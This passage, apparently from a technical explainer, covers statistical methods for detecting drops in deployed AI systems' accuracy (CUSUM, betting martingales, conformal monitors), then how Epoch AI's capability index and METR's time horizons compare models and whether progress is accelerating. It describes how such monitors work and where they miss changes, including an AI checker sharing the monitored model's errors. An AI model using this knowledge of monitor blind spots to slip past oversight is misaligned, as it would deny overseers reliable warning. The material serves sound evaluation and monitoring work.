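Suppose an AI system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. An error is twice as likely after the fall, so each error adds $\log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$ to the running sum. Each correct answer adds $\log(0.8/0.9) = -0.12$. While accuracy is 90%, the average step is −0.037, and the sum keeps returning to zero. At 80%, the average step is +0.044. With a threshold of 5, the alarm then takes about $5/0.044 \approx 110$ items on average.

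False alarms at this threshold occur about once every 5,000 items. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average time to a false alarm grows like $e^b$, where $b$ is the threshold, while the average delay is about $b/D$. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 therefore makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and adds only about 70 items to the delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) attributes this favourable trade-off to the negative average step before the change, which makes the sum restart.

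No procedure has the shortest delay for every time of change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the compromise he proposed in 1971. The engineer sets a minimum for the average time to a false alarm and looks for the procedure with the smallest worst-case average delay. Later work proved that CUSUM is optimal by this standard when the distributions before and after the change are known.

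In practice, engineers seldom know in advance how far accuracy will fall. If it falls to 85% when the engineer has set up CUSUM for 80%, the average step in the running total is only +0.004, and the alarm takes roughly three times as long as it would for a fall to 80%.

### Betting that something has changed

Newer methods measure the evidence of a change by the wealth $M_t$ of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and places a bet before each item. Each result multiplies the wealth by a factor that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the accuracy example, an error could double the wealth and a correct answer multiply it by $8/9$. At 90% accuracy the average factor is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 8/9 = 1$, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If accuracy falls to 80%, the average factor rises to 1.11, and the wealth tends to grow.

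Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a gambler gets lucky in such a game:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha.$$

A gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 would yield more than one dollar on average, which fair bets don't allow. A monitor that bets this way and raises an alarm when its total reaches $1/\alpha = 20$ therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs. This bound, Ville's inequality, covers every fair way of betting, so the threshold can be higher than a particular monitor needs. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) develops more efficient thresholds for monitors that run for a limited time.

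A gambler who keeps making a fair bet can still lose almost everything. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth changes by the same steps as the CUSUM sum, so it falls by 0.037 per item on average while accuracy is 90%. After 1,000 items the gambler typically has about $10^{-16}$ dollars left. If accuracy then drops to 80%, the gambler needs about 890 more items to win back the losses and reach 20 dollars. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting its sum to zero whenever it would become negative, but these resets are also why it eventually raises a false alarm.

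### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales make it possible to bet without knowing either distribution. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game.) Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give a clear account of them. The monitor computes a score $v_t$ for how unusual each item is, such as the size of a model's error or how uncertain the model was. It then ranks the score among all $t$ scores so far:

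$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i : v_i > v_t\} + u_t\,\#\{i : v_i = v_t\}}{t},$$

where $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the order of the data carries no information, as in a stationary process with independent items, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that they are not. For example, multiplying the wealth by $1 - (p_t - 0.5)$ is a fair bet on small p-values. A p-value of 0.02 raises the wealth by 48%, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%.

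The test weakens after a change because each new score joins the pool that later scores are ranked against. Suppose the pool starts with 100 old scores, and every score after the change is higher than all of them. The first new item has a p-value of at most 0.01. Once 900 new items have joined the pool, the next p-value can fall anywhere from 0 to about 0.9, almost as if nothing had changed. If the test doesn't detect the change early, it may never detect it.

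In early 2026, according to Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Shaer and colleagues proposed conditional conformal martingales, which compare every new score with the same fixed reference set. New data can't contaminate such a set, but it is only a sample. If its scores happen to be a little low, ordinary new scores will look high, and a gambler could profit from the accident without any change. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge a penalty on every bet. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of reference scores at or below the new one. A bet $\eta$ between −1 and 1 multiplies the wealth by

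$$b(\eta, \hat{p}) = 1 + \kappa\left[\eta\left(\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the wealth from going negative and $\epsilon$ is a margin for error in the reference set. In the simplest version, $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ for $n$ reference scores, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the margin is too small. With 1,000 scores and $\delta$ at 5%, $\epsilon$ is 0.043, so the gambler profits only if the average of $\hat{p}$ moves above 0.543 or below 0.457. With $\alpha$ also at 5%, the overall chance of ever raising a false alarm is just under 10%.

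This gambler, like the one who bet on falling accuracy, loses money as long as nothing changes. Shaer and colleagues limit the losses by ignoring small bets and sitting out a warm-up period, but someone has to decide which bets count as small and how long the warm-up lasts without knowing how long the data will stay the same.

Liu and colleagues remove these settings by starting a new gambler at every round. They divide the single starting dollar among all of the gamblers in advance. The one assigned to round $s$ gets

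$$\pi_s = \frac{1}{\log_2(s+1)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(s+2)}$$

and holds it as cash until then. These shares add up to 1, so the total is still the wealth of a single fair game and Ville's inequality applies. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, but has a tiny stake. For a change after 4,000 items it is about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ dollars, which has to grow about eight-million-fold before the alarm.

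Growth of that size takes less time than it might seem, because wealth compounds. The table gives the approximate average delay for each approach when accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the odds are known.

| Items before the change | CUSUM, threshold 5 | One gambler betting throughout | A new gambler every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 70 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 890 | 320 |
| 4,000 | 110 | 3,370 | 360 |
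| **False alarms if nothing changes** | **About one per 5,000 items** | **At most a 5% chance of ever having one** | **At most a 5% chance of ever having one** |

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated scores and on images. In one simulation, the average score rose by one standard deviation after a quiet period of up to 4,000 items. An older method, by Shaer and colleagues, took a median of 24 items to detect an immediate change and 216 to detect one after the longest quiet period. With the new method, the delay grew by only two to four items each time the quiet period became 2.7 times as long. In the image tests, the score was a classifier's uncertainty, and up to 8,000 clean photographs came before badly corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images and the longest quiet period, the new method detected the change after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the older method.

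The older methods did better in one case, when the corruption began after 125 images and their warm-up had kept them from losing money. All the image corruptions were at the highest severity, so delays would probably be longer for the milder changes that an engineer is more likely to miss. The theory covers only a switch to one new distribution, although the method also worked on gradual drift in simulations.

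### How rare false alarms have to be

In the table, the delay with a new gambler every round still grows slowly as the quiet period gets longer. Liu and colleagues proved that some growth is unavoidable for any monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, even if it uses the exact distributions before and after the change.

Their proof divides the items from $t$ to $2t$ into windows of $d$ items each. If nothing changes, the chances of a false alarm in the separate windows add up to at most $\alpha$. There are about $t/d$ windows, so in at least one of them the chance is no more than about $\alpha d/t$. Now suppose the change comes just before that window. To detect it promptly, the monitor must be likely to raise an alarm there, although the same alarm would be extremely improbable without a change. It has only $d$ new observations to go on, and each provides $D$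 units of evidence on average. The window must therefore be long enough that $dD$ is of the order of $\ln(t/\alpha)$. For every large $t$, some change between $t$ and $2t$ has an average delay of at least about

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4D} \ln \frac{t}{\alpha}.$$

This result doesn't apply to CUSUM because CUSUM's guarantee is weaker. It guarantees only a minimum average time to a false alarm, so a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. In exchange, the worst-case delay in detecting a change doesn't depend on how long the data were stable beforehand. The average can also mislead, because a detector that averages one false alarm per 5,000 items still has about a 55% chance of raising one in the first 4,000.

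Which guarantee is better depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer only has to look at a few dozen recent answers, a false alarm every few weeks is acceptable in exchange for quick detection. If the alarm takes a medical system out of use, a firm limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is probably worth the slower detection.

### Ranks instead of a penalty

The penalty for an imperfect reference set is expensive when the set is small. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to do without it. The $n$ reference scores divide the number line into $n + 1$ gaps, and the rank of a new score is the gap it falls into. If nothing has changed, the probability that the score at time $t$ falls into gap $j$, given all the earlier ranks, is exactly

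$$\frac{1 + N_{t-1,j}}{n + t},$$

where $N_{t-1,j}$ is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. With three reference scores there are four gaps, and the first new score has a one-in-four chance of landing in the top one. If it does, the next has a chance of two in five, because the first hit suggests that the top gap covers a lot of the distribution. A gambler who bets against these exact odds needs no safety margin, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, with no added $\delta$.

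The exact odds also fill a gap in earlier work. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one frozen reference set without proving that the usual guarantee still holds. Its monitor had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for four classifiers on test data without a shift, but that result covers only the run lengths tested.

Kuang and Xia's method needed fewer observations than Shaer and colleagues' method, especially when the reference set was small. Kuang and Xia tested it by monitoring a classifier's uncertainty on badly corrupted images. With 30 reference images, their method detected 80% of the corruptions within 23 new images, while the older method needed 3,757. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, Kuang and Xia's method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations.

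Kuang and Xia also found a type of change that Shaer and colleagues' method misses. If scores spread out equally in both directions, their average rank stays in the middle, so a bet on higher or lower ranks wins nothing. In simulations of such changes, the method detected almost none within 1,000 observations, while a version that bets on scores moving towards or away from the extremes detected nearly all. Liu and colleagues' method also bets on the average rank, so it would presumably miss these changes.

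Kuang and Xia compared their method with Shaer's, as did Liu and colleagues, but neither group compared its method with the other's. The method with a new gambler every round has the better guarantee after a long quiet period, because its delay grows with the logarithm of the period's length, whereas Kuang and Xia's bound grows with the square root.

Even an endless stream of new data can't make up for a small reference set, because it eventually shows what the new distribution is but adds nothing to what is known about the old one. Kuang and Xia proved that this limits every method that makes no assumptions about the distributions. For example, suppose the average of a normally distributed score moves by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference scores and $\alpha$ at 5%, the chance of ever detecting the change is at most 72%.

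### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many changes in data do no harm, and an engineer who had to respond to an alarm for each one would soon ignore all alarms. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that its training and test images differ, although the split was supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The difference had no worrying effect on accuracy.

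The data an engineer monitors determine which changes can set off an alarm. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) simulated a robot whose training examples included tables of slightly different colours. A conformal martingale computed from the raw images grew quickly when the colour changed. When Majumdar trained the robot's vision to discard such differences, the martingale computed from its internal features stayed low, and the robot also coped better with new colours. Monitoring such features lets an engineer ignore harmless changes, but it would also miss a change in the table's colour that mattered.

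A more direct approach is to monitor the errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method computes an upper confidence limit for the error rate on old data and a lower limit for the rate on new data, with the lower limit valid at all times at once. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the user chooses, which means the error rate has probably risen by more than that tolerance. The data may shift in any way, but the loss (the numerical penalty for an error) must be bounded.

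When conditions vary, their method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 items and then 20%, with a tolerance of five points. The running average reaches 15% only after another 1,000 items, and statistical uncertainty delays the alarm further. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a separate test at every item and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, but the guarantee then covers only the average time to a false alarm.

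Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet on each loss as it arrives. If the acceptable error rate is 15%, an error might multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.85 and a correct answer by 0.85. This bet is fair when the error rate is exactly 15%, loses on average below that rate and gains on average above it. So a fall in the error rate, or a rise from 5% to 10%, gives the gambler no advantage.

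WATCH is designed to tolerate mild covariate shift and to suggest what caused an alarm. It runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors. When the inputs change, it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, so that the second martingale compares errors on similar inputs. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the old data contain plenty of similar patients, and the monitor adjusts without an alarm. If the patients are much older than any in the old data, reweighting can't correct for the change, and both martingales grow. If a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, only the martingale on errors grows, which points to concept drift.

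Liu's method and Kuang and Xia's method can work from inputs alone and flag any change that shows up in the score. WATCH and the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas and of Timans and colleagues can ignore harmless changes, but they need to be given the correct answers.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that, after an alarm, people find the correct answers only for the items that a classifier test most confidently marked as new, so that the engineer can measure the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant finding answers for between a hundredth and a thousandth of the items. Because these items are the most unusual, the check can overstate how much accuracy has fallen on the rest.

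### What the inputs cannot show

No statistical method can detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$ from the inputs alone if $P(x)$ stays the same. For example, an election can change the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" without changing how people ask it. A monitor that receives only the questions then gets data from the same distribution before and after the change, so its chance of raising an alarm is the same as if nothing had happened.

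Correct answers supply the missing evidence and can help identify the type of shift. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) ranks each item only against earlier items with the same answer. One martingale then grows if the inputs that go with an answer have changed, and a separate one grows if some answers have become more or less common.

Checks on a system's answers often come back late and cover only some of them. Suppose a system handles 100 requests a day, people check a random tenth of them, and each check takes two weeks. CUSUM needs about 110 checked answers to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Those come from 11 days of requests, so the alarm goes off about 25 days after the change, when the system has handled about 2,500 more requests. The sample has to be random. If people check only the answers that users complain about, a change in who complains looks like a change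 in accuracy.

An automatic checker, such as a second AI model that marks the answers, can give a faster but noisier signal. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. When true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the share of answers it flags rises from 18% to 26%. Each flag is weaker evidence than a confirmed error, so CUSUM needs about 250 items instead of 110 to detect the drop. But the checker can mark every request as it arrives, and 250 requests arrive in two and a half days.

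This works only while the checker's error rates stay the same. If both models learned the name of the previous prime minister, the checker will accept the outdated answer, and the share of answers it flags won't change. Engineers therefore still need people to check some answers, both to catch errors the two models share and to measure how often the checker is wrong.

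## Comparing AI models tested in different years

An analyst comparing two AI models released years apart usually has to use results from different tests, because evaluators replace a test once the best models score close to 100% on it. In the earlier example, the older model got 70% on last year's questions and the newer one got 65% on this year's. If certain assumptions hold, the analyst can work out which of them is better by using a third model's scores on both tests.

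### Linking two tests

The standard tool is item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Exam boards use it to put candidates who sat different papers on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI by treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. The expected score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

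$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores climb from near 0% to near 100% as capability rises.

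Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the third model scored 95% on last year's test and 50% on this year's. Running the formula backwards, 95% means that the model's capability is $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ units above the difficulty of last year's test. A score of 50% means that it equals the difficulty of this year's. The two difficulties are therefore 2.9 units apart. With last year's difficulty set to zero, every model gets a place on the same scale:

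| AI model | Last year's test | This year's test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70% | 11% (predicted) | 0.85 |
| Took both tests | 95% | 50% | 2.94 |
| Newer | 97% (predicted) | 65% | 3.56 |

The newer model is 2.7 units ahead, despite its lower score.

Scores near 100% are a poor basis for linking two tests, because a small change in the score greatly changes the estimated gap in difficulty. If the model that took both tests had scored 98% on the old one instead of 95%, the gap would be 3.9 units instead of 2.9. Scoring 53% instead of 50% on the new test would change the gap by only 0.12 units.

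### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the original study, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the scale depends heavily on the models that happen to have been tested on several benchmarks. The researchers left out any model with three or fewer scores.

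The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. It does not use dates or computing power. According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 41 benchmarks. Its staff explain in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they keep old benchmarks such as MMLU and WinoGrande. Current models get nearly everything right on these, but including them extends the scale back to earlier models.

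The data do not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 (*Epoch Capabilities Index*). Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model's score can change slightly when results for other models are added.

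### One ability and constant difficulty

The formula gives each AI model a single number for capability, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of bug fixing, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Including more software benchmarks in the index could have reversed the overall order.

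The formula also gives each benchmark the same difficulty for every model in every year. Leaked questions break this assumption. Suppose the model that took both tests had seen some of last year's questions in training, and that this raised its score on last year's test from 85% to 95%. The true gap between the difficulties is then 1.7 units, not 2.9. The leak makes the newer model's lead over the older one look like 2.7 units instead of 1.5, even though neither of those two models saw a leaked question.

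Training a model specifically for a test can push the estimate the other way. If the linking model had been trained for this year's test and its score had risen from 50% to 65%, the new test would look easier than it is, and the newer model's estimated lead would shrink from 2.7 units to 2.1. Using many linking models averages out accidental errors of this kind, but not a leak that affects most of the models. The index also has no way to discount a score inflated by training for one benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges this and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If they do, the index understates how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

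### The Bayesian version

Ho and colleagues drew the original error bars by moving one capability away from its best estimate until the fit became 5% worse. These bars show how tightly the data constrain each estimate, but not the probability that the true value lies inside the bar.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and uses the data to work out how probable each combination is. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists the benefits as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. Separate error bars are a bad guide to such comparisons because the errors in AI models' scores are related. If a benchmark is harder than estimated, every AI model that did well on it deserves a higher score. An analyst may therefore be quite sure that one AI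 model is ahead of another while being unsure of both scores. A Bayesian model can give the probability that the first is ahead.

The new estimates still depend on technical choices, such as how to handle perfect scores (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). On a logistic curve, only an infinitely capable model would score 100%, so an analyst may clip a perfect score to a slightly lower value. With a slope of 1, clipping it to 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and clipping it to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The choice matters most for the strongest models because they get most of the perfect scores.

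### How METR computes a time horizon

METR takes the difficulty of a task from people instead of inferring it from AI scores. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and gives the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from quality checks. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

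$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is the slope and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $t = h$, the predicted chance of success is one half. With a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

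An agent with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent also may not be able to replace an experienced employee for two hours, because the people METR timed did not know the projects. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

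The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

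### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite, and this gives a rare check on how much a horizon depends on the tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definition or human time of 53, so only 102 tasks carried over unchanged. The AI models were the same as before, but their horizons moved:

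| AI model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the later GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one, a difference of nearly two doublings. The revision also made progress since 2023 look faster.

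METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. The estimates should therefore have moved less than the intervals allow. The new estimate for the later GPT-4 was 3.6 minutes, just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

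The software METR uses to run the tests changed too, but this probably explains little. When METR ran three models on the new suite with both the old and the new software, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other, and the other two models' horizons also barely changed. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall.

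Only 14 of the 33 models have estimates on the new suite. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and METR skipped some that were far behind the frontier when they came out. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The long-run chart therefore joins old estimates for these early models to new estimates for later ones. Since the revision lowered the estimates for both versions of GPT-4, it might have lowered the estimate for GPT-3.5 too, but nobody has measured that.

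### When the tasks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. METR's suite reached this point quickly. Even in January, METR wrote that the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. On 8 May 2026, it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

On a logistic curve, the information that one attempt gives about a model's horizon is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task with even odds and 0.02 for one that the model solves 98% of the time, so about 13 such easy tasks provide as much information as one with even odds. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, most of the 228 tasks are easy. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The rest have estimated times,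 so the scale is least certain at the horizons of the newest models. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, did not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, for both of these reasons.

New tasks are slow to make. METR needs successful human attempts, and a single attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled person a working week.

Epoch AI can extend its index by adding harder benchmarks, but it also needs models that score in the middle of the range on them. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. Each new link between neighbouring tests also adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.3 units, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 0.6 units.

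In the title of its next update, on 20 November 2026, METR acknowledged that capabilities have become harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

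METR has kept the time horizon and extended it upwards. The update's appendices also describe a modelling method called MCI, so the horizon no longer seems to be METR's only way of summarising results. The open-ended tasks reveal a weakness in the models that a longer suite of the old kind would have missed. A program can check whether code runs but not whether a new evaluation is worth using, and a single horizon based mainly on tasks a program can check would hide how weak the models are at the other kind. But scoring by people brings back the problem that graders' standards can drift.

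### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that depends on the speed of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes it as overall capabilities improving twice as fast as they ever did over a sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research. Determining whether progress is twice as fast requires a scale with equal intervals, on which one unit is the same amount of progress everywhere. Epoch AI states that the ECI is linear in this sense, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

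In August 2026, Gregory Lewis disputed this for every existing measure of AI capability, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. An arbitrary zero and unit don't matter, since the ratio of two temperature rises is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a nonlinear conversion between scales can change such ratios. Suppose a time horizon goes from one hour to two in the first year and then to eight in the second. Progress was twice as fast in the second year if measured in doublings, but six times as fast if measured in hours. Both scales put the models in the same order, and the data don't show which one is proportional to capability.

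Lewis uses METR's results to show that measuring capability in hours gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings instead avoids that conclusion, but Lewis suspects that this scale mostly reflects how people work. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, steady gains in ability will appear as exponential gains in the horizon. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6 percentage points more of the tasks.

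The distances between models on the ECI come from the choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 70% to 90% on a benchmark represents 1.6 times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 70%. The two rises are equal on a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis points out that this line fitted the data about as well in Ho and colleagues' comparison. Lewis thinks the choice changes only the details. A bigger worry is that the formula assumes the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

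One reply is that different measures agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had tested to find a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The relation, with the horizon in minutes, is

$$\text{horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58).$$

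It gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, and 3.8 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 1.60. The ratio is 48, closer to the 61 that METR found with its new suite than to the 26 from the old one, even though the study came out before METR revised its suite. Two models are too few to prove much, but one would hope for this kind of agreement if both measures track something real. A reader of Lewis's essay went further and replied that the two measures express the same thing in different units.

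Lewis largely accepts that, but argues that the two measures could agree because they share a fault. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures, and three of them, including the ECI and the time horizon, showed faster progress from about 2024. Models that reason step by step arrived around then, but so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones with many steps. Long tasks magnify small differences. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, but raising its accuracy on each step to 95% raises that to 60%. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration in both measures at once when models move from one kind of test to the other.

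There is some evidence for this. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep in the ECI as earlier ones. METR's fit also behaves strangely at the join. If one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50% sooner. However, the ECI gives each benchmark its own slope to allow for such differences, and Lewis concedes that it may have done so correctly. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, but the acceleration may still have been real.

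Another reply is that a scale doesn't have to be the true one to make useful predictions. One commenter on the essay observed that engineers look for measurements that predict the outcomes they care about and keep checking whether they still do. By that standard, both scales do well on tests. The ECI formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, although it was fitted to those same results. Cotra used time horizons to make a forecast that was precise enough to check, and it looked wrong within weeks.

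Predictions about work outside the tests have been less accurate. According to Lewis, horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR first found that AI help slowed software engineers down by 20% and later, with many caveats, that it sped them up by 20%. Neither of METR's figures could have been predicted from the chart. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning if it refers to doublings of the horizon on a fixed set of tasks, or to points on a given version of the ECI. A policy that applies it to capabilities overall has to specify the measure in advance. Otherwise, people who agree on all the data can still disagree about whether AI has crossed the threshold.

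## Telling a change in the pace of AI progress from noise

AI progress is uneven even on an agreed scale. The best ECI score rose by less than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by about six points between September and December 2024. Analysts must distinguish a lasting change in pace from this unevenness, often with fewer than twenty models that beat every earlier score when they came out.

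### One line or two

The usual test fits the data twice, once with a straight line and once with a line that bends at a date $\tau$:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - \tau).$$

The slope is $b$ before the break and $b + c$ after it. The bent line never fits worse than the straight one, because $c = 0$ gives the straight line back. Analysts therefore penalise the extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

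$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of squared distances between the data and the line. The model with the lower BIC is preferred.

Epoch AI applied this test to 17 record models in data from December 2021 to December 2025. Its program tried 5,000 break dates and chose 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. That is 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. Allowing the break reduced the typical distance from the line from about 3.7 points to 2.9, which lowered the first term of the BIC by about 9. The two extra parameters, $c$ and $\tau$, added $2 \ln 17 = 5.7$. The BIC therefore fell from 50.4 to 47.0, which favours a break.

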